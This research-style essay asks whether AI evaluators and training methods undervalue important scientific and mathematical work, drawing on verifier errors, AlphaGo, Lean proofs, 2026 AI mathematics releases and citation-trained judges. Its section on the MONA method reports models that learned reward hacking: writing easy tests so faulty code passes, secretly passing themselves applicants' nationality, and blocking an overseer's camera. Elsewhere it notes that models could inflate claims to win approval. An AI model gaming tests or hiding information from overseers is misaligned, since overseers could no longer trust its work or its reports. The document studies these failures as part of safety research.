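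The model could do the mathematics, but in 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese answers it had put angle brackets around the number. The verifier never accepted a wrong answer, so $J$ was about 0.36 in Japanese and 0.93 in Chinese. The other two models formatted their answers differently, and exact matching rejected their correct answers most often in English. Testing the verifier on a fixed list of sample answers did not reveal these differences between languages, because the list contained the same variations in every language.

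When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for only a number, the gap between languages nearly vanished, and a little extra training on the format removed it completely. But in another small test, training on rule-based rewards did not remove the gap. Correct answers rose from 44 to 50 out of 68, while the gap between the verifier's lowest and highest error rates across languages went from 0.42 to 0.50. The test had only 17 problems, so this increase may be due to chance, but the model showed no sign of having learned to avoid the verifier's errors. Xu and colleagues also found correct answers being rejected throughout their training runs. Models seem to adapt readily to one simple rule, but less completely to a checker with many small faults that vary from question to question.

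### From form to importance

These verifiers rejected correct answers because of wording, brackets and function names, and none of them was supposed to judge importance. Concluding that training also suppresses important work requires three assumptions: the evaluator's score is meant to reflect importance, the evaluator consistently marks down some feature that is more common in important work than in other work, and the model sometimes produces important work. If all three hold, the same arithmetic applies with "important" in place of "correct". The second assumption is the weakest. The finding that AI scores fall as papers become more disruptive gives it some support, but that evidence comes from a few models and modest samples.

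The closest evidence is about evaluators that fail to follow the work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge solutions to about 4,400 problems without seeing the right answers. The models rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, they rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

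Judges often worked out their own answer and compared the solution with it. On the hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. The weak students who marked others' grammar tests probably went wrong in the same way. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, the judges' verdicts were worse than random guesses ($J$ was negative). The researchers did not train a model on these verdicts, and the judges were again assessing correctness. But removing brackets will not make a judge accept a correct solution if the judge's own answer is wrong.

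Training may also lose important work when the verifier checks only correctness and never rejects a correct answer, so that every correct method earns the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that in their simplified model, with a perfect verifier, the correct method that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. That method appears in more of the sampled answers, so training reinforces it more often.

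A method's share of the correct answers grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the shares. Suppose a model uses three correct methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46, so the first method's share grows and the other two shrink, though all three earn full reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model should slow this, while a reward model biased toward typical answers would speed it up. If important methods are usually rare at first, they will tend to be among those that disappear.

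### Whether important work can take an accepted form

The experiment with English answers is encouraging for undervalued work if a model can always express an important idea in a way the evaluator accepts. This is sometimes possible. For example, a fuller, more modern version of Heegner's proof would have been easier to check. But his readers also distrusted complex multiplication, which he could not have avoided by rewording because the proof depended on it.

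Rewording would have done little for his result on congruent numbers, since readers already accepted the proof and the best evidence of its importance came decades later. But a sum is the same in Chinese as in English, and 18 is the same number without its brackets, so the model in those experiments could give up what the verifier rejected and keep everything of value. When an evaluator objects to the idea itself, the model can earn the reward only by giving it up.

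Even when rewording would work, training may not lead to it. A model that gets no reward for an unusual method can explain the method in familiar terms or switch to the usual one. If both earn the same reward, the analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests that the model will end up with whichever option was more common at the start. That is probably the usual method, since the text the model learned from contains far more examples of it. None of these experiments measured how often models reword an unusual method and how often they drop it.

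When a judge scores importance, a model could also learn to describe its work as important. If the judge believes such claims, they raise the reward whether or not the work is good, as "Certainly" did in the arithmetic experiment. A reward based on a human overseer's approval could be exploited in the same way. Important work might then be rewarded, but so would any other work described as important, and training would do little to favour work that actually is.

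## Judging work that exceeds the evaluator

A program can learn a board game without anyone judging its moves, because the rules determine who won and training can use that result. Programs trained this way have repeatedly found strategies that experts thought were bad. In mathematics and science, somebody usually has to judge the work, and in 2026 AI systems began producing it faster than people could read it.

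### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver, who was at the match, as saying that shocked Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague explaining the games to staff stopped in surprise and tried to work out why AlphaGo had played the move. Everyone there was unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go.

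AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence that any single move was good, since a player can win despite a mistake. But AlphaGo had learned from a huge number of games against itself, and training made the moves that tended to lead to wins more likely, regardless of what a professional would have thought of them. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about one time in ten thousand. By the formula for typicality bias, a reward model with bias of weight $\alpha$ would have scored such a move about $9.2\alpha$ lower than one that every human would play, while a reward for winning would not penalize it for being unusual.

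The results then changed the experts' opinions. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, but later dropped some of them for its own, which professionals now study. Dharna and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found human play has improved as players have broken with tradition.

Poker players made a similar mistake about overbets, which are bets much larger than the pot. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals while sometimes betting about $10,000 into a pot of $100. Its developer Noam Brown says that good players had long ignored overbets because bad players go all in for no reason. They treated a strong strategy and a weak one as the same, as an evaluator does with works it cannot tell apart. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

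Good results do not persuade every expert. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy game Diplomacy, describes a program that did extremely well by playing Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval one. He suspects copying its opening would improve his average, but he doesn't play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. If he had been scoring the program's moves, he might have marked this opening down even after seeing it work.

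Games suit this kind of reward because they end quickly, a program can play millions of them, and the only aim is to win. The value of a mathematical idea may take decades to become clear, as it did with Heegner's method.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a nearly definitive test of correctness. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if every step follows. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the argument.

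People still have to check that the formal proof proves the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, although no proof of it will ever pass.

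Most statements are much easier to check than their proofs, but some are not, because Lean's trusted library lacks the definitions they need. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of that library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions.

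Even so, Lean greatly reduces what an evaluator has to understand. With a Lean proof, Heegner's reviewers could have confirmed that he was right by reading only the statement and its definitions, but they could not have learned from these what his method was good for.

### Sorting 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did.

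Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that an average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. Reading a result takes far longer. If a specialist needs two weeks to understand one paper, a release of 722 papers would take one specialist about 28 years. Hundreds of specialists could share that work once, but a monthly release of that size would occupy more than 300 of them full-time.

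Readers therefore had to decide where to start. Leech and colleagues found that 90 of the solved problems appeared on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They then commented on individual results, covering their significance, originality, practical use and likelihood of leading to further work. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. They called its significance unprecedented, said it had no practical use, and noted that four other papers in the release already cited it.

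Other readers started with problems they knew. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picked highlights from theoretical computer science, including the answer to a question he and a colleague posed in 2007. The probabilist Olle Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, pointed to papers on percolation, the study of how fluids or connections spread through random networks. He had tried and failed to solve some of those problems in the 1990s and early 2000s.

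This method depends on who is reading. In August OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one on a problem that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) says he felt the importance of several of the questions "in my bones". But he had never heard of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, until it was resolved.

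All these readers sorted the release mainly by which questions the results answered. Some also commented on originality, but none could rank the results by the ideas in the proofs, because hardly anyone had understood them yet.

### The Library of Babel

The mathematician Daniel Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* describes the problem of finding good proofs in a mass of AI output. The title refers to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. Every truth is somewhere on its shelves, but the librarians find almost nothing except gibberish.

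Litt was writing about First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems ten technical problems from their own research. Panidapu reports in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that language models solved between six and eight of the ten, and quotes Litt's remark that these solutions sit amongst "an enormous amount of garbage". Experts had to separate the correct solutions from the rest, and they did not always agree. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia.

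Lean can filter out incorrect proofs when they are written in a form it can check. The remaining theorems are all true, but there are still far too many of them. A computer can print true statements such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 forever, and can vary a known theorem in countless ways that interest nobody. The evaluator still has to find the important proofs among the correct ones, and no program can do that by applying rules of logic.

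### Results that mathematicians hailed at once

Mathematicians responded quickly and generously to the best AI work of 2026, which suggests that they could recognise its importance. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) said that no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". One arrived the next month, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems.

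Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians believed that no arrangement does much better than a square grid, where the number of such pairs grows barely faster than $n$. OpenAI's announcement, excerpted in tedsanders's forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, states that for infinitely many values of $n$ there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The original proof did not say how large $\delta$ is. If it were 0.01, the extra factor $n^\delta$ would reach ten only at $n = 10^{100}$. The result mattered even if the gain was that small, because it showed that a long-held belief was wrong.

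Experts saw this immediately. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Litt called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". The sceptics did not dispute this either, and Gary Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" before discussing its limitations.

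OpenAI's ten results of 1 August drew an equally quick response from at least one specialist. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that all ten came with Lean certificates. Yuen's post, dated the next day, opens with "Wow". He felt at once that some of the results were important, including new proofs that certain computations need large circuits and a proof that it is hard even to approximate the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular lattice nearest to a given point.

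Mathematicians celebrated a theorem whose proof they could not read. The October release included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard even to find a solution close to the best one. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the paper seemed to come from somebody on psychedelics, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to gather the key claims from across the text. Heegner's reviewer also found parts of his proof unintelligible, and the field ignored it for over a decade. But Lean had checked the Unique Games proof, and nobody doubted the theorem's importance.

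### Whether a problem carries its importance in advance

In all these cases, mathematicians had decided long before that the problems were important, so anyone who trusted the proof knew that it mattered. No one has made that judgment in advance about a new concept or the answer to a question nobody has asked. Evaluators might therefore recognise AI solutions to famous problems quickly and still miss other important AI work. The quick successes can neither confirm nor refute this hypothesis, because OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that people had already posed.

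Heegner's paper fits the hypothesis well. Readers accepted his theorem on congruent numbers, an old and respectable subject, but missed the importance of his method, which didn't answer a question anyone was asking. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may contain something similar. Moshkovitz describes a completely new error-correcting code, built by a strange recursive construction, which she calls "alien craziness". The code might be useful only for this proof, or it might matter more than the theorem, and we can't tell which from the conjecture's fame.

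A problem's fame can also overstate the importance of a result about it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions a famous conjecture for which experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. A reward based on how well known a problem is would be high even for settling the versions that experts care about less.

Another possible explanation for the lack of celebrated new concepts from AI is that models have not produced many. In the interview *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), from the month before OpenAI's large release, Litt praises the unit-distance result but argues that current models struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. Publicity could also explain part of the fast response. OpenAI asked Gowers for a commentary and had Litt help verify the proof, and few unknown authors can get such readers.

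Experts sometimes recognise the value of answers to questions nobody asked. When a group of mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for OpenAI's October results, Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan. In reality, Hardy recognised the value of Ramanujan's strange formulas soon after they arrived in 1913, although, according to the usual account, two other Cambridge mathematicians had already returned them without comment.

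The October release would allow a fairly direct test. Specialists could list the new techniques in a sample of the papers and rate how important each theorem and each technique is. Ten years later, researchers could check which theorems and techniques other mathematicians had used. If the hypothesis is right, the early ratings will predict the use of the theorems much better than the use of the techniques.

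In a quicker experiment, researchers could show mathematicians a theorem from outside their specialty, telling half of them that it answers a well-known question and the other half nothing about its history. If the second group rates the theorem much lower, part of what looks like recognition of its importance comes from being told about the question. Some of the theorems used should be ones that answered no known question but later proved useful, to separate this effect from deference to famous names.

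### Answers that nobody had noticed

An answer can go unnoticed even when a famous mathematician posed the question. In a January 2026 study, researchers at Google DeepMind ran the AI system Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they classified 13 as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the published literature. Aletheia produced seemingly new solutions to the other five, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts only four.

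In those eight cases, the problem had already been solved, but the people who kept track of the problems did not know. Eight out of 700 is about 1.1%, and the true share could be higher because Aletheia may have missed other published solutions. The neglect may have been harmless, because most Erdős problems are minor and the authors may not have known they were solving one. But it shows that an answer gains importance from its question only if people who care about the question see the answer.

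It also makes novelty hard to credit. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a literature search by a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved. The search found none for this problem, and the write-up concludes that it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved autonomously with no known earlier solution. The result was mathematically minor and could be proved with known methods, so it is famous because an AI solved it.

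Searches like Aletheia's can reduce undervaluation with little effort. A system that matches forgotten theorems to listed questions can recover work that readers passed over, but it cannot recover a theorem that answers a question nobody has listed.

### Rewarding outcomes or approval

A developer who wants a model to do research beyond human understanding can reward outcomes, as in Go. Yang and colleagues list code tests, formal checkers, game results and observable changes in an environment as sources of such rewards. With rewards like these, a model can get credit for a strategy that every evaluator would have rejected.

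Judging work by its score rewards cheating as well as good work. Dharna and colleagues emphasise that the process that found move 37 also produces reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The score and the goal are the same in Go, but rarely in research. A model rewarded for citations could write papers that invite citation, and one rewarded for experimental results could tamper with the instruments.

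*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes another option. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn long plans that pay off only at the end. MONA trains each step only on

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The model still learns to take steps that prepare for the future, but only if they look useful to the overseer.

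Suppose a task has two steps and the model can follow a usual plan or a strange one. The first step of either plan earns no immediate reward.

| Plan | Overseer's approval of the first step | Reward at the second step | What ordinary training counts for the first step | What MONA counts for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Strange | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the strange plan and MONA favours the usual one. These numbers would be the same whether the strange plan's 10 points came from a discovery or from tampering with the score. MONA blocks either one without anyone having to detect it.

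*MONA* tests the method in three settings where models given ordinary training learn to cheat over several steps. In one, a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself learned to write easy tests that a faulty program could pass. In another, a model assessing loan applications learned to pass itself hidden information about an applicant's nationality so that it could match biased past decisions. In the third, a simple agent on a grid had to push a box into a hole under a camera, and learned to block the camera to keep collecting reward for more boxes. Agents trained with MONA did not learn these tricks, although their overseers were no better at spotting them.

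The DeepMind researchers concede that MONA, though safer, can produce a worse-performing agent than ordinary training does if the overseer cannot foresee which steps will help later. A Go program whose overseers mistook move 37 for an operator's error would have been unlikely to learn it. A model trained with MONA can also still learn to make a single step look better than it is, but the researchers consider this kind of reward hacking easier to deal with.

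The loss depends on what counts as a step. If a model submits a whole proof at once and Lean accepts it, the immediate reward is the same whether or not the overseer understands any of it. So MONA would not have stopped a model from proving the Unique Games Conjecture in a single step. It would hold back work that pays off only later, such as a new definition, an odd experiment or a method with no use yet. Human evaluators are also most likely to miss the importance of these kinds of work.

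### Whether the price is worth paying

One view is that undervaluing good work is a small loss worth accepting for safety. A good idea that earns no approval today does no damage, and the overseer may learn to appreciate it later, as Go players did after 2016. A plan that games the measure can do great damage, especially if the system is powerful and the measure is something like a company's profits. The experiments with faulty verifiers support this view, since wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, while rewarding certain wrong answers stopped or ruined it. So does Aaronson's argument for keeping human understanding central. He expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understand them, so an idea that stays opaque may be worth less to people than it seems.

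The opposing view is that relying on approval discards the work people want superhuman systems to do. Dharna and colleagues argue that these systems can find superhuman insights because they are rewarded for high returns regardless of human precedent. An overseer who could already see the value of every good step would need the system only to save labour. Another worry is that developers who reward outcomes will get stronger systems and overtake more cautious developers.

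This objection goes too far where checking work is easier than producing it. An overseer can approve many steps they could never have thought of, so a system trained on approval can still surpass its overseer at finding good steps, though it can't reliably surpass the overseer at recognising them. How serious this limit is depends on how much valuable work looks worthless to a careful overseer with AI help, and nobody has measured this.

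A rough calculation shows what else matters. Consider only the plans that score well but that the overseer would not approve. Suppose a share $p$ of them are genuine, each genuine one brings a gain $G$, and each of the others causes a loss $L$. Rewarding outcomes is worthwhile if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, more than half of the plans must be genuine. If one gamed plan does enough harm to cancel the good of twenty genuine ones, the genuine share must exceed 95%. In Go, $p$ is close to 1 and a bad plan loses only a game. For a formal proof with a carefully checked statement, $p$ is also high and a mistake does little harm, so requiring approval would mostly block good work. An AI system that runs a laboratory or a company could cause much larger losses, and its overseers would often have trouble telling whether an unfamiliar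 plan was genuine.

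## Judging by later outcomes, and what it costs

Nobody can reward a model today for what its ideas will be worth in thirty years. But we know what happened to millions of older papers, and a developer can train a judge to predict those outcomes from the papers' text. The judge can then score new work immediately, though it can recognise importance only to the extent that the records it learned from reflect it.

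### Learning from pairs of papers

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on citation records. They paired papers on the same narrow subject from about the same time and labelled the more-cited one as better. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 30 and 20 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs, about five-sixths of them in physics.

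The judge is a language model that reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks a paper. During training it earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests it had to pick the right paper twice, with the order swapped the second time, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. The largest version of the newer Qwen3 model did as follows:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
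|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| All fields, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Conference review scores instead of citations | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |

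Memory is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because the papers from the end of 2025 appeared after the release of Tong and colleagues' base model. Fame doesn't explain it either, because the judge improved by a similar amount on pairs linked to the same computer scientist. The gain in biology is only nine pairs and could be luck.

The main test used easy pairs, in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on it without any special training.

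The result for review scores is the most relevant to undervaluation. The judge was trained only on citations, but it agreed with conference reviewers more often than it predicted citations correctly. These pairs were easy too, since they came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions. Still, a judge that agrees so well with reviewers has probably learned many of their preferences, and would then repeat many of their mistakes.

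### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model. A second model read the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposed eight ideas for follow-up research. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won, so an idea that won five received 0.71.

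To test the result, they asked three other language models to choose between ideas from the trained model and ideas from the same model before training. The trained model won 81.5% of the time. But when they repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on citation data.

The three evaluators also predicted which of two ideas would get more citations, the same question the judge was trained to answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write ideas that other models predict will be popular. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so we don't know whether any of them were good.

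### Rejected papers that people later cited

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, applied a similar method to papers that reviewers had turned down. They collected 19,317 machine learning submissions from 2018 to 2025. Of the 10,253 rejected ones, they matched 2,365 to a later publication and set these aside for testing. They first taught a small language model to write reviews, then trained it further on 5,567 accepted papers with a reward based on citations. If $r$ is the model's rating from 1 to 10 and $c$ is the number of citations, the reward is

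$$R = 10 - 1.8\,\left|\,r - \min\!\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right)\right| + B$$

where the bonus $B$ is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it 7 or higher, and 0 otherwise. Rewards below 1 count as 1.

| Citations so far | Target rating | Reward for a rating of 2 | Reward for a rating of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 10.4 |

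If nobody has cited a paper yet, the model earns more by rating it badly, whatever its merits.

The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with later citations across all 2,365 test papers. Among the 1,000 most cited papers, the correlation was 0.776 for the model and 0.492 for the human reviewers. The correlation of 0.612 is more useful because an editor can't know in advance which papers will be among the 1,000 most cited.

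The human correlation of 0.492 is also hard to believe. Among those 1,000 papers, the most cited tenth averaged 214 citations and a human rating of 5.32, while the least cited tenth averaged 6 citations and a rating of 5.06. For bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.492 would put the two groups' average ratings about 1.8 standard deviations apart. The gap of 0.26 points could be that large only if human ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is hard to square with three of the 211 most cited papers getting 7 or more. If the averages are right, reviewers could barely tell the most cited papers from the least cited, and the model's lead is larger than reported.

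Some of the model's figures also conflict. Its average rating for the 200 most cited papers was about 6.4, but Rasool and colleagues also report that only 30 of the top 211 got at least 6, and only 12 got at least 8. These counts can't produce an average of 6.4 even if every other paper scored just under 6. The study is therefore weak evidence for any exact number, though its general finding agrees with that of Tong and colleagues.

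The model read only the opening of each paper, because the instructions and the paper together had to fit into 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). When it was given just the title and abstract, its correlation on the top 1,000 fell only from 0.776 to 0.741, so it was evidently predicting citations from each paper's topic and presentation. It could not have checked a long proof or a full set of experiments, and an editor who used it would still need someone else to check that the paper was correct.

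The model ranked papers better than reviewers did, but it still found few of the overlooked ones. It gave a score of 7 or more to 20 of the 211 most cited papers (9.5%). In a separate set of 91 rejected papers, 20 had become highly cited. The model's nine highest-rated papers included three of these, and the reviewers' top nine included one. Nine papers chosen at random would have included about two on average.

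### Researchers with opposite tastes

Citations combine the choices of a whole community. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to predict the choices of individual scientists. Their system uses hindsight only during training. A "student" model scores a research proposal without access to later evidence. A "teacher" model, which is given that evidence, identifies why the student's score was wrong and revises the student's written scoring guide. For example, if proposals kept earning high novelty scores for unsupported claims, the teacher could add a requirement for better evidence.

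Fan and colleagues then adapted the system to seven researchers in quantum algorithms, using 15 comparisons from each, and tested it on ten more from each. It scored 0.693, weighted by the researchers' confidence, compared with 0.680 without any personal data. With 70 test comparisons, that difference amounts to about one comparison, so it could easily be luck.

Two of the researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals, so no single ranking can satisfy both. If every funder used the same trained judge, an idea that didn't fit the preferences it was trained on would be rejected everywhere, as an unfamiliar paper is when all its reviewers share a blind spot. Judges trained on different people's choices might at least make different mistakes.

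### What citation labels get wrong

A judge trained on citations learns to predict popularity, and its predictions can be self-fulfilling. Rasool and colleagues warn that if editors give less visibility to papers with low predicted impact, those papers will attract fewer citations. The next judge would then be trained on citation counts that seem to confirm the predictions.

Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers look weak in citation counts made that early. The test that best rules out memory therefore uses the labels that are most unfair to novel work.

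Waiting longer helps, but some papers take longer to be recognised than any developer would wait. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, an article in Works in Progress (2023), describes a 1911 paper by the pathologist Francis Peyton Rous. He filtered the cells and bacteria out of a chicken tumour, and the remaining fluid still gave a healthy chicken cancer. The cause was a virus, but the field recognised the paper's importance only after 1951. In training data collected in 1950, the paper would probably have been labelled the less important one in most of its pairs, and training would have taught the judge to mark down similar work.

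Other labels are wrong because, as with Pearson's 1901 paper, scientists use a method without citing its source. These failures would barely affect a judge's overall accuracy. If one pair in 1,000 contains an important paper nobody has recognised yet, a judge that gets every such pair wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers with delayed impact, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. A developer could also train the judge only on papers at least thirty years old, but it would then learn what mattered to scientists thirty years ago.

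### Searching for rare papers

Even a very good detector would struggle to find overlooked work because there is so little of it. Suppose 130 papers in a million are both overlooked and important, which matches the lower estimates of delayed recognition. A detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$0.8 \times 130 = 104 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}870 \approx 9{,}999$$

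It flags about 10,100 papers, but only 104 of them are papers it was meant to find. About 99% of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 99% of all papers correctly.

The detector's usefulness depends on what happens to the papers it flags. If a specialist spends an hour on each one, finding each important paper takes about 97 hours, compared with about 7,700 hours when reading at random. That is a great improvement for someone who wants a reading list, but a funder who gave money to every flagged paper's author would waste nearly all of it.

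| Overlooked and important papers per million | Flagged papers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10,800 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 17,900 | 45% |

Searching where overlooked work is more common therefore helps a great deal. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors also helps a great deal. It would keep about 183 of the 10,100 flagged papers, 83 of them correctly. But two detectors trained on the same citation records would probably share many errors, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

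These figures also overstate accuracy. When Rasool and colleagues' model flagged nine of the 91 rejected papers, it caught 15% of the highly cited ones and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the rest.

### Measuring an evaluator's false negatives

To find out how often an evaluator misses importance, a tester needs work whose importance became clear only after the evaluator's knowledge ends. The tester removes names, institutions and journal titles, and mixes each important work with ordinary correct work from the same field and period. The evaluator then scores everything without knowing which is which.

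Suppose there are 50 important works, each with nine ordinary ones, and the evaluator may accept 50 of the 500. If it accepts 15 of the important works, its false-negative rate is 70%. Random selection would give 90%, and a perfect evaluator would get 0%. With 50 important works, the margin of error around 70% is about 13 percentage points. Without the ordinary works, an evaluator could get a perfect result by praising everything.

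The tester also has to check that each work could have been useful to somebody by the evaluator's knowledge cutoff. Otherwise a low score may be reasonable. Rous's paper is a borderline case, because biologists at first lacked the techniques to explore his finding fully. Citations shouldn't be the only evidence of importance, or the test will favour judges trained on citations. Specialists could instead document what later researchers did with each work.

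The hardest part of judging by later outcomes is finding an evaluator whose training data doesn't already include them. A new AI model is trained on almost everything published up to a few months before its release, and very few works go from obscure to important in that time. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1950 and test it on papers that became important later, but its judgments might be very different from those of current models. Rasool and colleagues say that a strict test of their system would require retraining it with fixed cut-off dates for both papers and citations.

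A developer can avoid this problem, though more slowly, by having today's judges score a random sample of new work, storing the scores, and comparing them with what people have used ten or twenty years later. But any test of this kind leaves out important work that nobody ever recognises. The importance of that work is probably harder to see, so the true false-negative rate is likely to be higher than the measured one.

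### Partial lotteries

Institutions can also reduce undervaluation by relying less on fine judgments. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used one. One argument for lotteries comes from a remark cited in Guthrie and colleagues' review of grant research, that reviewers can usually identify the top 20% to 30% of applications but would need "a crystal ball or time machine" to pick out the top 10%.

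The fair evaluator from the noisy-signal model illustrates both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose nearly all proposals are in familiar areas and the funder can support about one in 21. The table compares the chances of two proposals, both of significance 3. The lottery is open to every proposal that looks at least average.

| Method of selection | Familiar proposal | Unfamiliar proposal |
|---|---|---|
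| Reviewers choose the best | 99% | 1% |
| Lottery for all the money | 9% | 9% |
| Reviewers allocate half the money, a lottery the other half | 94% | 5% |

A full lottery gives unfamiliar proposals a real chance, but usually rejects important proposals that reviewers would have recognised. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* similarly objects that the usual lottery design can fund one proposal while rejecting another that is clearly better. Splitting the money avoids most of this loss.

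The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tried a split of this kind from 2017 in "Experiment!", a programme for risky ideas. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the applications the jury considered fundable, including those already chosen, into a drum and drew the same number again.

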